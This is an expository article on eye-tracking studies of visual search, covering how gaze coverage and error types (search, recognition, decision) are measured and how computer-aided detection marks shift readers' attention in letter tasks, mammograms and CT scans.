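Suppose an analyst is looking at a barn, and there is a truck 3 degrees away. The truck is in the resolution field because the analyst could identify it if someone pointed it out. It is also in the attentional field, but during this fixation the analyst might attend to a few other shapes near the barn and never consider the truck. The analyst's eyes then jump to a car park 8 degrees away. The car park was in the exploratory field because it seemed a likely place for a truck, although the cars there were too far away to identify.

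*Eye Movements in Medical Image Perception* illustrates the limit on attention with a clock face. If you look at the centre, you can read each number in turn, but you may not immediately notice that one is out of sequence.

Lago's method, in which viewers hold their gaze steady while an image appears briefly, measures the resolution field. Researchers can estimate the attentional and exploratory fields from saccades during an ordinary search. If a saccade lands on the target, the person probably noticed the target from the previous fixation, so the lengths of these "targeting" saccades indicate the size of the attentional field. The lengths of the remaining "search" saccades indicate the size of the exploratory field, which is how far people move their eyes when they have not found the target.

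Wu and Wolfe compared targeting and search saccades in a grid of 80 letters spaced 2.5 degrees apart, one of them a T and the rest Ls. Each participant clicked on 500 Ts. After each click, a new T appeared elsewhere and all the letters rotated at random. The researchers counted a saccade as targeting if it landed within 1.5 degrees of the T's centre and came within five fixations of the click. Targeting saccades averaged 3.7 degrees and search saccades 4.4. The area from which three quarters of the saccades came was 1.45 times as large for search saccades, so the exploratory field was somewhat larger than the attentional one.

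This method works less well on mammograms, where the saccades that first reached a mass were slightly longer on average than search saccades (4.2 degrees against 3.9). Wolfe and colleagues think readers sometimes jumped to a place where masses are common and happened to land on one they hadn't noticed beforehand. Gaze recordings can't separate these lucky saccades from real detections, so the researchers could not map the attentional field precisely. The same problem is likely in aerial images, where an analyst knows to check roads and car parks.

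### Covered but not inspected

In the letter experiment, when the T was 2 degrees from fixation, the next saccade went to it less than half the time. If people processed everything near the point of fixation, their eyes would go to any target that close. Sometimes, though, a person recognises the target too late to cancel a saccade that is already planned. Wu and Wolfe allowed for this by counting any of the next three saccades, and by that measure people looked at the T 70% of the time. Wolfe cites this figure in Guided Search 6.

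The figure for the next saccade rose to about two thirds when people looked for a red vertical bar among red horizontal and green vertical ones, because colour and orientation helped guide the search. It fell to about one third when the Ts and Ls looked more alike.

Wu and Wolfe attribute this to the short duration of a fixation. A circle with a radius of 4.5 degrees contained about 12 letters. The search times suggest that people processed one letter every 40 to 50 milliseconds, so they could process five or six in a 250-millisecond fixation. People mostly found the T because several fixations fell close to it, which gave them several chances.

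Other researchers dispute that people shift their attention from item to item while their eyes are still. *Covert-attention shifting superseded* (2026) explains simple searches by eye movements and the limits of early vision. On that account, people may overlook a nearby T because of crowding. Wu and Wolfe accept that people might instead process all the nearby letters at once, but incompletely. On any of these accounts, a person can fail to recognise a target that lies well inside a circle.

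The same happened with mammograms, which have no rows of letters. Even when a mass was only 2 degrees from fixation, the next saccade went to it about 30% of the time. In searches where the reader found the mass, one of the next three saccades reached it about 60% of the time. Longer fixations did not make the next saccade more likely to go to the mass, and may have made it less likely.

People can even look straight at something conspicuous without reporting it. In an earlier experiment that Wolfe and colleagues describe, 24 radiologists searched lung CT images for nodules, and the last case contained a picture of a gorilla about 48 times the size of an average nodule. Most of the radiologists (83%) did not report the gorilla, and most of those who didn't had fixated on or near it. They were looking for small white nodules, though, so the result is weaker evidence of how often people overlook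 the thing they are searching for.

Gaze recordings are therefore better evidence that someone did not inspect a place than that they did. A viewer who never looked near the truck is unlikely to have examined it, provided that the radius suits the target, but a viewer who looked close by may or may not have examined it.

### Coverage as a probability

One way to allow for this is to give each location a probability of having been processed, instead of counting it as covered or not. If one fixation gives a location a 30% chance and another gives it a 20% chance, the combined probability is:

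1 − (1 − 0.3) × (1 − 0.2) = 44%

Coverage is then the average probability across the whole image.

For the letter displays, Wu and Wolfe estimated the probabilities from how often one of the next three saccades reached a T at each distance. To decide where the field ends, they laid gaze paths from searches with no T over displays that contained one, and calculated how often the searcher would have found it. A field with a radius of about 8 degrees reproduced the real hit rate of 87%, although anything from 5 to 10 degrees was plausible. By this measure, people processed 56% of the letters when they found the T and 82% when they missed it.

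For mammograms, the probability was about 25% at the point of fixation and fell to 5% about 10 degrees away. These values come from how often the next saccade went to the mass, minus how often it would have landed there by chance. The 25% figure seems low for a place the reader looked at directly, since it would take eight fixations there to reach 90%. The calculation assumes that what a person processes in one fixation does not depend on the others, which Wolfe and colleagues call an oversimplification.

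They therefore repeated the analysis with two other fields, one with a radius of 5 degrees and a 70% chance of processing everything inside it, and one with a radius of 2 degrees and a 100% chance. The 2-degree field gave much lower coverage, but all three versions showed the same pattern. Coverage was lowest when readers found the mass. When they missed it and clicked on nothing else, they had covered about as much as when they correctly called a mammogram normal.

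So these misses did not come from unusually short or narrow searches. But three quarters of the mammograms contained a mass, so this may not hold when targets are rare. The agreement between the three versions is a good reason to recalculate any comparison of coverage with several radii. A difference between two groups of searches that appears with only one radius is weak evidence that the groups searched differently.

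### Other ways to measure a search

A simpler measure is the share of targets that the searcher never fixated. According to *Simple eye-movement feedback during visual search is not helpful*, roughly a third of the nodules missed in lung cancer screening were never fixated. This measure also needs a radius to define what counts as fixated. In a mammogram study, Wolfe and colleagues counted a mass as fixated if the eyes landed inside a box around it or within 1.5 degrees of its centre, while an early study of chest X-rays used 2.8 degrees. A fixation 2 degrees from a small target would therefore count in the X-ray study but not in the mammogram study.

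The time to the first fixation on a target measures how quickly the target attracted the searcher's gaze. Searches in which the person never fixated the target have no such time. If researchers leave those searches out, an aid that makes people overlook the hardest targets could appear to make them search faster.

Coverage also doesn't reflect how long each fixation lasted, so researchers measure dwell time too. For missed targets, dwell time helps sort misses into search, recognition and decision errors. For empty areas, it helps distinguish a shift of gaze from a shorter search. For example, people working without an aid might spend 15 of 20 seconds on the parts it would leave unmarked. If they spent 10 of 20 seconds there with the aid, that would suggest a shift of gaze, while 10 of 13 seconds would suggest a shorter search.

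Some researchers measure search coverage without an eye tracker. In *Visual search behavior and performance in luggage screening*, Rieger, Heilmann and Manzey (2021) showed novices an X-ray of a bag for a fifth of a second and then covered it in grey. The novices used the mouse to move a small window that revealed only the part of the bag beneath it. The window showed about 6% of the image, enough for a whole gun or knife, and the researchers measured the total area each person uncovered. On bags without a weapon, people uncovered less with a 5-second limit than with a 10-second limit.

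With this method, researchers know exactly which parts of the image were visible, and they need no calibration. But people may not inspect everything in the window, and moving a mouse is slower than moving the eyes. After the initial glimpse, they also can't use peripheral vision to decide where to look next. The method may therefore show fairly well whether time pressure or an aid reduces searching, but not how much of a bag people would search with the whole image in view.

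### Why target-absent images give the fairest comparison

Coverage, like search time, is easiest to interpret when the image has no target. If a mark leads a searcher straight to the target and the search ends there, coverage will be very low even though the searcher made no mistake. Comparing coverage on images with targets would therefore make an aid that helps people find them appear to make people careless.

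On target-absent images, coverage measures how much of the image people looked at before giving up, although a false alarm can still end the search early. In the mammogram study, each search ended when the reader clicked on a suspected mass, and readers did so on about half of the normal images. Researchers can compare only the correct "absent" answers, but if an aid changes which images cause false alarms, the images left with and without the aid may not be comparable. Asking people to report every target they find reduces this problem because the search continues after each click.

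To tell whether a searcher missed a particular target because they never looked at it, researchers need images with unmarked targets and a record of where people looked on each one. Coverage on target-absent images can't show this.

### What makes coverage figures unreliable

**Tracker error.** Wu and Wolfe excluded 10 of their 52 participants because the tracker had lost their gaze too often, and Wolfe and colleagues excluded 7 of 24 because of poor or incomplete recordings. The remaining recordings can also have gaps, and each missing fixation may lower measured coverage. If an aid makes people lean forward or look away from the screen more often, the lost data could be mistaken for a less thorough search.

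If the tracker records every fixation 1 degree too far to the left, total coverage will hardly change, but the circles will be in the wrong places. A circle 5 degrees in diameter would still share 75% of its area with the correct one, but for a circle 2.1 degrees in diameter, this falls to 42%. Smaller circles therefore need a more accurate tracker, especially when checking whether someone looked at a particular unmarked spot.

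**Zooming and panning.** Eye trackers record positions on the screen, so if the viewer can move or enlarge the image, researchers must also record which part was displayed at each moment. At four times the magnification, the same circle on the screen covers a sixteenth as much of the image. The target is also larger, so the viewer may notice it farther from fixation, and a radius that was right before zooming may be too small. But before zooming, the target may have been too small to recognise even at the centre of gaze, in which case no radius would have been right.

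Searchers who can move themselves or the camera also choose where to look from. *Real-world visual search goes beyond eye movements* (2025) found that people searching a real environment used a wide range of head and eye movements. They often returned to places they had already seen, particularly when there was no target. The percentage of a single flat image that was searched does not capture these choices of viewpoint.

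A coverage measure for video would have to count places at particular times, because a viewer who inspects a road at the start has not inspected it for a truck that arrives ten seconds later. The eyes also follow moving objects smoothly, often at well below 40 degrees per second, so software designed for still images may record a long pursuit across the screen as a single fixation.

**Image stacks.** A CT scan is a stack of slices that the reader scrolls through, so researchers have to measure what share of a volume was searched. It isn't clear how far the functional visual field extends into neighbouring slices. UC Santa Barbara's *Three-Dimensional Disadvantage* describes a possible strategy in which readers keep their eyes on one spot while they scroll back and forth. A flat map that combined all the slices would show only one covered spot, although the reader had examined that spot at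 every depth.

In *Under-exploration of Three-Dimensional Images Leads to Search Errors for Small Salient Targets*, Lago, Jonnalagadda and colleagues found that participants explored too little of three-dimensional image stacks with their eyes and overestimated how much they had explored. They missed many small targets that were easy to find in a single flat image, but not larger targets, which they could notice farther from fixation. Low coverage therefore caused more misses when the functional visual field was small.

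The same circle around a fixation covers a larger share of a smaller image. Wu and Wolfe's screen measured about 40 by 23 degrees, and the images in the mammogram study measured about 17 by 21. A circle 5 degrees in diameter would cover 2% of the screen but 5% of a mammogram. Researchers also divide the searched area by different totals, such as the area of the whole image or only the breast.

In *Influence of AI Decision Support on Radiologists' Performance and Visual Search*, radiologists' fixations covered 11.1% of the breast without AI and 9.5% with it. Wolfe and colleagues used their probabilities to estimate that readers looked at most of a mammogram when it contained no mass. The two studies used different displays and methods, so the gap between their figures does not show that one group of readers was several times more thorough than the other. The fall from 11.1% to 9.5% is more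 informative because both figures come from the same study.

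## Sorting missed targets by how long they were looked at

A searcher can miss a truck by never looking at it, by glancing at it and moving on, or by studying it and taking it for a boulder. A coverage figure for the whole image can't separate these cases, but a record of where the eyes went around that truck often can. In 1978 Kundel, Nodine and Carmody used such records to sort the lung nodules that clinicians had missed in chest X-rays:

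- **Search errors (30% of misses):** the clinician never fixated the nodule.
- **Recognition errors (25%):** the clinician fixated it briefly and moved on.
- **Decision errors (45%):** the clinician looked at it for longer but did not report it.

So the clinicians had looked at 70% of the nodules they missed. The names are based on interpreting a brief look as a sign that the reader did not find the spot unusual, and a long look as a sign that the reader did but then judged it harmless.

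Accounts of this early work disagree about the cut-off between brief and long looks. Wolfe and colleagues give 480 milliseconds, while Brunyé and colleagues give 600 milliseconds of looking within 2.8 degrees of the nodule. A follow-up study by the original group lends some support to a cut-off of roughly this length. Looking straight at nodules for 300 milliseconds was enough to detect 85% of them, and looking for longer improved decisions but not recognition.

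### Working through one miss

Suppose an analyst searches an aerial image and answers "absent", although there is a truck at the edge of a wood. To classify the miss, a researcher adds up the durations of all fixations within a chosen radius of the truck. If there were none, the miss was a search error. Otherwise, the researcher compares the total with the cut-off.

In this invented recording, only four fixations came within 3 degrees of the truck:

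| Distance from the truck | Duration |
|---|---|
| 1.2° | 220 ms |
| 1.4° | 210 ms |
| 2.3° | 250 ms |
| 2.7° | 180 ms |

Wolfe and colleagues used a radius of 1.5 degrees for most targets and a cut-off of 480 milliseconds. By that rule two fixations count, the total is 430 milliseconds, and the analyst made a recognition error. Other settings give other answers for the same eye movements:

| Radius | Total dwell time | Class with a 480 ms cut-off | Class with a 1 s cut-off |
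|---|---|---|---|
| 1° | 0 ms | Search | Search |
| 1.5° | 430 ms | Recognition | Recognition |
| 2.8° | 860 ms | Decision | Recognition |

Adding the fixations together also matters. The longest single fixation lasted only 250 milliseconds, so a rule based on the longest fixation alone would never classify a miss here as a decision error.

The same thing happens with real readings. Mondal, Carter and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Search and Decision Errors in Liver Metastasis Detection*, combined two eye-tracking studies, with 25 and 31 readers, of the same 40 abdominal CT scans. They used only two classes of error and a cut-off of 2 seconds, so their "search errors" include brief looks that would count as recognition errors in Kundel's scheme. They then labelled each of 75 metastases (tumours that had spread to the liver) by the kind of error that was more common when readers missed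 it. Search errors were more common for 37 of the 75 with the 2-second cut-off, but for only 30 with a 1-second cut-off.

### Why the proportions differ between tasks

For flat medical images, most studies find that search errors are a minority:

| Task | Search | Recognition | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chest X-rays, Kundel, Nodine and Carmody | 30% | 25% | 45% |
| Chest X-rays, four experienced radiologists | 0% | 35% | 65% |
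| Mammograms, three experts | 25% | 25% | 50% |
| Mammograms, novices | 29% | 42% | 29% |
| Mammograms, 17 readers of mixed experience | 34% | 27% | 39% |

The row without search errors comes from Manning, Ethell and Donovan's *Detection or decision errors* (2004). They tracked radiologists' eyes on 45 X-rays containing 33 nodules. The radiologists fixated every nodule they missed, for 3.1 seconds on average, and 65% of these looks exceeded the 1-second cut-off for a decision error. With a 480-millisecond cut-off, the share of decision errors would have been the same or higher.

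Some of these percentages are based on very few misses. The three mammography experts in Elizabeth Krupinski's 1996 study missed eight cancers in total, so "25%" means two cancers.

The rules of the task can also change the proportions of each type of error. In the study by Wolfe and colleagues (the last row of the table), a click ended the search. Search errors made up 40% of the misses when readers clicked on something other than the real mass, compared with 25% when they clicked on nothing, probably because some readers clicked before their eyes had reached the mass.

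Search errors appear to be more common in chest CT. In a study by Rubin and colleagues, radiologists searched an average of 26.7% of the lung in a little over three minutes, according to Diagnostic Imaging, a news site for radiologists. One radiologist's gaze passed near 100 of the 157 nodules, and the radiologist reported 47 of those. This radiologist never looked at 57 nodules and looked at 53 others without reporting them, so about half of the misses were search errors. Another radiologist's gaze passed near 124 nodules, of which they reported 103, so 33 of their 54 misses (61%) were search errors.

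*Eye Movements in Medical Image Perception* suggests a reason for such a shift. Separate slices make it easier to tell a nodule from the tissue around it, which should reduce decision errors, but radiologists have many more images to get through and more pressure to hurry. How they move through the slices may matter too. Some, called drillers, keep their eyes on one part of the lung while scrolling quickly through its depth. Others, called scanners, look widely across each slice and scroll slowly. *The cognitive and perceptual processes that affect observer performance*, a review of research on lung cancer detection, puts search errors at 60% for scanners and 30% for drillers.

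Some images with depth produce few search errors, though. *What do we know about volumetric medical image interpretation* describes a virtual flight through the colon in which almost all the misses came after the reader had looked at the target, and most were recognition errors. This is probably because the flight takes the viewer past every stretch of the wall. In stacks of breast images, most missed masses were recognition errors, while missed tiny calcifications were split about equally between search and recognition errors. That fits the smaller functional visual field for calcifications.

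Search errors, where the person never fixated the target, make up a larger share of misses in laboratory letter searches than on X-rays. *From "satisfaction of search" to "subsequent search misses"* (Adamo, Gereke and colleagues, 2021) reports that in displays that could contain two Ts, people had never fixated around half of the second Ts they missed. In comparable studies of chest and abdominal X-rays, few misses were of this kind. Adamo and colleagues offer two explanations, which they say nobody has tested. One is that radiologists know where abnormalities tend to appear, whereas a T can be anywhere. The other is that a nodule may resemble normal anatomy even when looked at directly, whereas a T is then easy to tell from an L.

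Peltier and Becker (2017) note in *Eye movement feedback fails to improve visual search performance*, based on their earlier work, that when targets are rare, people in laboratory searches most often miss them because they don't inspect them.

Neither set of proportions is a safe guide to how analysts miss vehicles, because searching aerial imagery could resemble either task. An analyst looking at unfamiliar ground may have as little idea where to look as a student searching for a T, but a vehicle under netting may be as hard to recognise as a nodule.

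### What the classes leave uncertain

A searcher can reject a target without looking at it directly. In the model of search in *Covert-attention shifting superseded*, people miss a target when crowding makes it look like a non-target in peripheral vision, so they have no reason to move their eyes to it. Researchers who sort misses by gaze would call this a search error, even though the searcher had taken in something about the target and dismissed it. The label may still be useful in practice, because a direct look could have corrected the mistake.

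Inferring a decision from a long look is harder to justify, because an eye tracker can't detect whether someone is attending to what they are looking at. An analyst whose gaze rests near the truck for a second may be examining the gate beside it. It can also be wrong to assume that a short look involved no decision. Mondal and colleagues acknowledge that a reader might consciously dismiss a metastasis as a harmless cyst in under 2 seconds.

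Kevin Berbaum and colleagues had radiologists describe their search aloud as they read chest X-rays, to try to avoid inferring decisions from dwell time. Fewer of the misses counted as decision errors by this method than by dwell time alone. However, the radiologists also missed fewer abnormalities when they talked, so speaking may have changed how they searched.

Long looks do carry some information. In the X-ray study by Manning and colleagues, when radiologists correctly judged a place to be free of nodules, they did so within a second 80% of the time. They looked at most of the nodules they missed for longer than that. Something about the missed nodules held their gaze, but that doesn't mean they considered each one and decided against it.

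A single cut-off is also unlikely to suit every target, because some take longer to recognise than others. A single radius has the same problem. In *Errors in Visual Search: How can we reduce them?*, Li, Wolfe and Hulleman had students look for a T among 24 letters on a mottled background. Some Ts were much fainter than others, so any single radius would misclassify some of the misses.

They therefore measured how close the students' eyes came to the T in each search that missed it, and compared this with how close they were when the students found one. In ordinary displays, the eyes typically stayed farther from missed Ts than from found ones, which suggests that the students had never looked directly at most of the Ts they missed. When boxes surrounded all the letters, the eyes came about as close to missed faint Ts as to found ones, so those misses looked more like recognition errors.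 Long looks at a missed T were extremely rare.

The smallest distance between any fixation and the target can be measured without choosing a radius, but it doesn't reflect how long the look lasted. It also tends to shrink as a search goes on, because with more fixations, one is more likely to land near any given point by chance. A comparison between long and short searches should correct for this, for example by also measuring how close the eyes came to non-targets.

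Researchers can also record readers' decisions directly instead of inferring them from gaze. *GazeXPErT* (2026), a collection of gaze recordings from experts reading cancer scans, counts a lesion as recognised only once the reader has deliberately selected it and then accepted, rejected or resized it. This gives firm evidence of a decision, but a reader who silently dismisses a lesion leaves no such record. Having to select every suspicious spot may also make people search more deliberately, as talking seems to have done.

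Li, Hulleman and Wolfe (2024), in *Errors in visual search: Are they stochastic or deterministic?*, sort misses by showing each display twice, at different points in the experiment. Someone who misses 20% of targets will miss the same target both times in only 4% of cases (0.2 × 0.2) if the misses are random, and in 20% if they depend entirely on the display. Misses were close to random when the letters were clearly visible, and harder displays produced a mixture. A second search is a good remedy for random misses. The method does not use gaze, so it does not show whether the person looked at the target.

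### Whether the classes respond to different causes

If the classes reflect real differences, something that makes targets harder to notice should increase search errors more than decision errors. Mondal and colleagues tested this using scans with a simulated lower radiation dose, which makes the image grainier. Ten other radiologists had read the scans at both doses, without eye tracking. At the normal dose, they missed 22% of the metastases prone to search errors, compared with 32% at the lower dose. For metastases prone to decision errors, the figures were 8% and 10%, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

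This support is weaker than it seems, because a significant change in one group and a non-significant change in the other do not establish that the effect differed between the groups. The direct test of that difference was inconclusive, so the lower dose might have affected both groups equally, relative to the normal dose.

In one of the studies that Mondal and colleagues drew on, 31 readers read the same 40 scans before and after a training programme. Their search errors fell from 10.8% to 8.1%, but they got no better at judging the lesions they had looked at. Familiarity with the scans may have contributed to the improvement.

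### What each explanation of cueing errors predicts

If an aid shifts people's gaze or makes them stop searching sooner, it should cause more search errors on unmarked targets. If people look at an unmarked target but trust the lack of a mark, the aid should cause more recognition and decision errors.

Imagine 100 unmarked targets, 70 of which people find without an aid. They miss ten through each kind of error. The aid could reduce the number found to 56 in either of these ways:

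| Invented results for 100 unmarked targets | Found | Search errors | Recognition errors | Decision errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No aid | 70 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| With aid: people look at a fifth fewer targets | 56 | 28 | 8 | 8 |
| With aid: people look at as many but trust the lack of a mark | 56 | 10 | 17 | 17 |

Recognition and decision errors fall slightly when people look at fewer targets, because people can't misjudge a target they never looked at. Researchers should therefore compare errors per 100 unmarked targets as well as each class's share of the misses. In the row where people look at fewer targets, decision errors drop from 33% of misses to 18%, which could mislead readers into thinking the aid greatly improved people's judgement.

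Researchers can't tell from search errors alone whether people shifted their gaze or stopped searching early, because both leave some targets never looked at, so they also need the timings.

Recognition errors are the hardest to interpret because people might look at an unmarked target only briefly for either of two reasons. They might trust the aid and dismiss unmarked shapes after a quick glance, or they might spend extra time on the marks and hurry over everything else. An increase in decision errors is better evidence of trust in the aid, because it means people looked at more of the unmarked targets for a long time and still did not report them.

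Trust in the cues could also produce search errors. An analyst might notice a truck-like shape at the edge of vision, see that it has no mark, and not bother to look directly at it. The eye-tracking recording would be the same if the analyst had never noticed the shape, so an increase in search errors shows that people looked at fewer unmarked targets but not why.

Experiments on aids also yield few misses to sort. In the chest X-ray experiment by Matsumoto and colleagues, 24 of the lesions had no box. A reader who missed a third of them would produce eight misses, or two or three in each class if they were evenly spread. Researchers have to pool misses from many readers before they can conclude much from a change in the share of misses in each class.

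## How marks draw gaze away from unmarked regions

In 2012 Trafton Drew, Corbin Cunningham and Jeremy Wolfe used eye tracking to study how an aid that is usually right can still make people miss targets. Their paper, *When and why might a computer-aided detection (CAD) system interfere with visual search?*, reports two experiments with 47 untrained observers, who looked for a T among Ls in cloudy visual noise. Half the displays contained a T. In searches with the aid, a simulated system marked 75% of the Ts and 10% of the Ls.

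Observers had good reason to pay attention to these marks. A mark was 7.5 times as likely to appear on a T as on an L (75% ÷ 10%), so it multiplied the odds that a letter was the target by 7.5. The lack of a mark multiplied those odds by 0.28 (25% ÷ 90%). A sensible searcher would look at marked letters first and need stronger evidence to accept an unmarked letter as the target.

False marks were also common enough that they could draw gaze away from an unmarked T. If the aid marks each L independently, a hypothetical display with ten Ls will contain at least one false mark about 65% of the time.

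### Better overall, worse on unmarked targets

In the first experiment, the aid mainly helped people locate the T:

| Type of search | Hit rate |
|---|---|
| With the aid, T marked | 97% |
| With the aid, T unmarked | 56% |
| Without the aid | 81% |

With the aid, people found nearly all the marked Ts but missed 44% of the unmarked ones, compared with 19% of all Ts without it. Because the aid was simulated, the Ts it left unmarked were not especially faint or well hidden, so the additional misses were caused by having the aid.

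The marks attracted people's gaze early. On average, observers first fixated a marked T after 530 milliseconds, or about two fixations into the search, and an unmarked T after 1,918 milliseconds. This gap could arise even if the marks did not delay people in reaching unmarked Ts, so any delay has to be measured against searches without the aid.

When a small circle around each fixation counted as covered, observers covered slightly less of the display with the aid (40.5%) than without it (42.4%). With a larger circle, there was no difference, so this is weak evidence that people searched less of the display with the aid.

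The fall in coverage also looks too small to explain the misses. People covered 4.5% less area with the aid than without it. If the hit rate for unmarked Ts had fallen in proportion, it would have dropped from 81% to about 77%, but it dropped to 56%.

Three explanations could account for the rest. Coverage counts blank noise and letters equally, so people could skip many letters without covering much less of the display. Averaging could also hide a large drop in coverage on the displays that mattered, those with an unmarked T and a marked L. Or people may have looked at the unmarked T and rejected it because it had no mark, in which case the aid changed their decisions as well as their gaze. Sorting the missed Ts by dwell time, with and without the aid, would help distinguish these explanations.

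### A larger fall in coverage without the extra misses

In the second experiment, the aid's marks mainly helped people identify letters rather than decide where to look. Observers covered 31.8% of the display with the aid and 38.5% without it. This reduction of about a sixth was much larger than in the first experiment. Yet observers did not miss significantly more unmarked targets with the aid, and it did not improve their overall performance.

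So coverage fell more in the experiment where the drop seemed to do less harm. If lower coverage were the main reason people miss unmarked targets, we would expect the opposite.

One possible explanation is that the lost coverage was mostly background. When searchers can easily see where the letters are, they can skip the spaces between them without hurting their search. Coverage of the whole display would then fall even if they looked everywhere a target could be. A better measure would be the share of letters, or of plausible truck locations, that they fixated.

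The second experiment may also have missed a real drop in the hit rate for unmarked targets. The aid left only a quarter of the targets unmarked, so estimates of that rate rest on relatively few searches, and a non-significant difference doesn't show that the rate was unchanged.

Together, the experiments are good evidence that marks change where people look and that an aid can make people miss more unmarked targets. They are much weaker evidence that the change in gaze causes the misses.

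### The fixed-time account

Search time did not differ significantly with and without the aid. Drew, Cunningham and Wolfe suggest that people spend a roughly fixed amount of time on each display, so time spent on marks leaves less for the rest of the display. If so, the marks shifted gaze without shortening the search, as with the radiologists who looked less at the rest of the breast when they had AI support.

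Suppose a searcher gives each display six seconds, enough for 24 fixations of a quarter of a second. Without an aid, the searcher looks once at each of two particular Ls, which leaves 22 fixations for everything else. If an aid marks those two Ls, the searcher might look at each one three times before rejecting it. That leaves 18 fixations for everything else, 18% fewer, although the search takes just as long.

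Marks could reduce the time people spend looking at unmarked regions even without a fixed search time, as long as people don't extend their search enough to make up for the time they spend on marks. A non-significant difference in average search time doesn't prove that the time was fixed, because correct marks could shorten some searches while false marks lengthen others, and the two effects could cancel out.

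Drew, Cunningham and Wolfe also suggest that marks may give people a sense of certainty, which leads to an incomplete search. This differs from running short of time, because people who feel certain would see no need to look further even if the marks were quicker to check.

An experiment could separate these explanations by varying the number of false marks on images with no target:

| Explanation | Total search time | Time spent on unmarked regions |
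|---|---|---|
| Search time is fixed and marks use some of it up | The same however many marks there are | Falls with each extra mark |
| People check the marks in addition to their normal search | Rises with each extra mark | The same as without the aid |
| People trust the aid and search less | Shorter than without the aid when there are no marks | Lower than without the aid, even when there are no marks |

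The number of marks would have to be unrelated to whether the image contained a target. Otherwise, people might search for longer or shorter because the number of marks changed how likely they thought a target was, rather than because of the time needed to check the marks.

Researchers could also give people extra time. If checking two marks takes a second, the fixed-time account predicts that showing the image for one more second and requiring people to keep looking should restore the lost coverage. People who had stopped looking because they trusted the aid might instead spend the extra second going back to the marks.

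### How good an aid has to be

Despite the extra misses on unmarked targets, the aid in the first experiment helped people find more targets overall. It marked 75% of the Ts, so the overall hit rate was:

0.75 × 97% + 0.25 × 56% = about 87%

Without the aid, it was 81%. In every 100 displays with a T, people using the aid found 12 more of the 75 marked Ts and about six fewer of the 25 unmarked ones than they would have found without it.

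An aid that marked fewer targets could do more harm than good. If s is the share of targets it marks, and the hit rates for marked and unmarked targets stay the same, the aid breaks even when:

s × 97% + (1 − s) × 56% = 81%

This gives s = 25 ÷ 41, or about 61%.

| Share of targets the aid marks | Overall hit rate, if the 97% and 56% stay fixed |
|---|---|
| 50% | 76.5% |
| 61% | 81% |
| 75% | 87% |
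| 90% | 93% |

But the two hit rates would probably vary with the quality of the aid. People may learn that a poor aid leaves many targets unmarked, and search the rest of the image more carefully. If the hit rate for unmarked targets rose from 56% to 65%, people would find as many targets with an aid that marked only half of them as with no aid. With a very good aid, people might rely more on the marks and find fewer than 56% of the unmarked targets. *Framing the fallibility of Computer-Aided Detection aids cancer detection* also found that information about an aid's mistakes can improve detection.

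The calculation also assumes that the aid leaves targets unmarked at random. Real software may fail to mark the same faint targets that people miss. Suppose that, without an aid, people would find only 60% of the targets the software leaves unmarked. To find 81% overall, they must already find 88% of the others, which leaves less room for the marks to help. If having the aid lowers the hit rate for unmarked targets by the same 25 points as before, from 60% to 35%, the overall hit rate is 81.5%, barely above the 81% without the aid, although the aid still marks 75% of the targets.

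This calculation also omits false alarms. An aid can raise the hit rate by making people say "present" more often, without necessarily making them better searchers. The 61% is therefore specific to this experiment, and an aid for finding vehicles in aerial images would need its own figure, measured by having people search the same images with and without it.

### Rare targets and an aid that answers questions

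Half the displays in the 2012 experiments contained a target. Drew, Guthrie and Reback (2020), in *Worse in real life*, used another artificial search task with eye tracking to study searches in which targets are rare. They found that simple marks, which are either present or absent, impaired detection of unmarked targets more at low prevalence than at high.

Low prevalence could increase the harm. When targets are rare, people already stop sooner and need more evidence to report one, and the lack of a mark gives them a further reason to do both. They also check more false marks for each real target, so false marks may take up more of their search.

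In a different experiment, Drew and colleagues gave people an interactive aid and found that it did not make unmarked targets harder to find. Kunar (2022) explains in *The optimal use of computer aided detection to find low prevalence cancers* that participants clicked on a part of the display to get the aid's recommendation about it. Such an aid can do little to pull gaze away from the rest of the image, because the searcher must choose a place before the aid responds. For the same reason, it can't help with a target the searcher never notices, so it is better suited to preventing decision errors than search errors.

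Drew and colleagues compared each kind of aid with unaided search but, as Kunar points out, did not compare the two kinds directly, so the result does not establish that interactive aids are better than simple marks. Participants also earned points for good performance, which may have encouraged them to consult the aid more than they otherwise would.

### Mammograms with marks from the start

Studies using real mammograms have found a similar disadvantage for unmarked targets, although they did not record gaze. Kunar, Watson and colleagues, in *Low Prevalence Search for Cancers in Mammograms* (2017), trained people with no medical background to look for cancers pasted into healthy mammograms. Each of the five experiments had 24 participants. In the experiments with an aid, the aid put a red box on 60% of the cancers. For another 20%, it put a box elsewhere in the image, and for the remaining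 20% it showed no box. About a quarter of the healthy images had a false box.

The table shows the share of cancers that people missed when only 2% of the images contained one. In one pair of experiments, everyone looked for the same cancer throughout. In the other pair, the target could be any of four cancers or four benign masses.

| What people looked for | No aid | Box on the cancer | Box elsewhere | No box |
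|---|---|---|---|---|
| One known cancer | 10.2% | 5.6% | 14.8% | 25.8% |
| Any of eight masses (cancers only) | 20.0% | 3.0% | 24.4% | 16.3% |

People looking for one known cancer with an aid missed significantly more of the cancers without a box than a separate group missed with no aid. However, the group with the aid searched 5,000 images at this prevalence over five sessions, while the other group searched 1,000, so boredom or a habit of answering quickly could have caused some of the extra misses.

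The aid did not reduce misses overall in that task. When the three kinds of cancer image are weighted by how common they were, the miss rate was 11.5% with the aid and 10.2% without it. This is roughly what we would expect, because an aid that marks 60% of targets is close to the break-even point from the letter experiment, although the comparison is between different people.

When people looked for one known cancer, they did worst on images without a box. If false marks do harm by attracting gaze, people should have done worst when the box was in the wrong place. Cancers were rarer in the images without a box (20 of 3,750, or 0.5%) than in those with a misplaced box (20 of 1,190, or 1.7%). People may have searched the unboxed images less because they had learned that these were almost always healthy.

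That can't be the whole explanation, because the order reversed when people looked for any of eight masses. They missed more cancers with a misplaced box than with no box, even though images with a misplaced box were again about three times as likely to contain a target. With so many possible targets, a box around healthy tissue may have been harder to dismiss and so taken up more of the search.

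The 24.4% probably also understates the harm. Participants answered only "present" or "absent", so someone who overlooked the cancer but mistook the contents of the box for a mass was still counted as correct. People answered "present" to 47% of the healthy images with a false box. If they made this mistake equally often after overlooking a real cancer elsewhere, they answered "absent" in only 53% of those cases, and the 24.4% implies that they overlooked about 46% of the cancers. The same rough correction gives 24% for cancers without a box and 23% for cancers in the experiment without an aid. By this estimate, misplaced boxes did nearly all the harm in the harder task, and the absence of a box did almost none.

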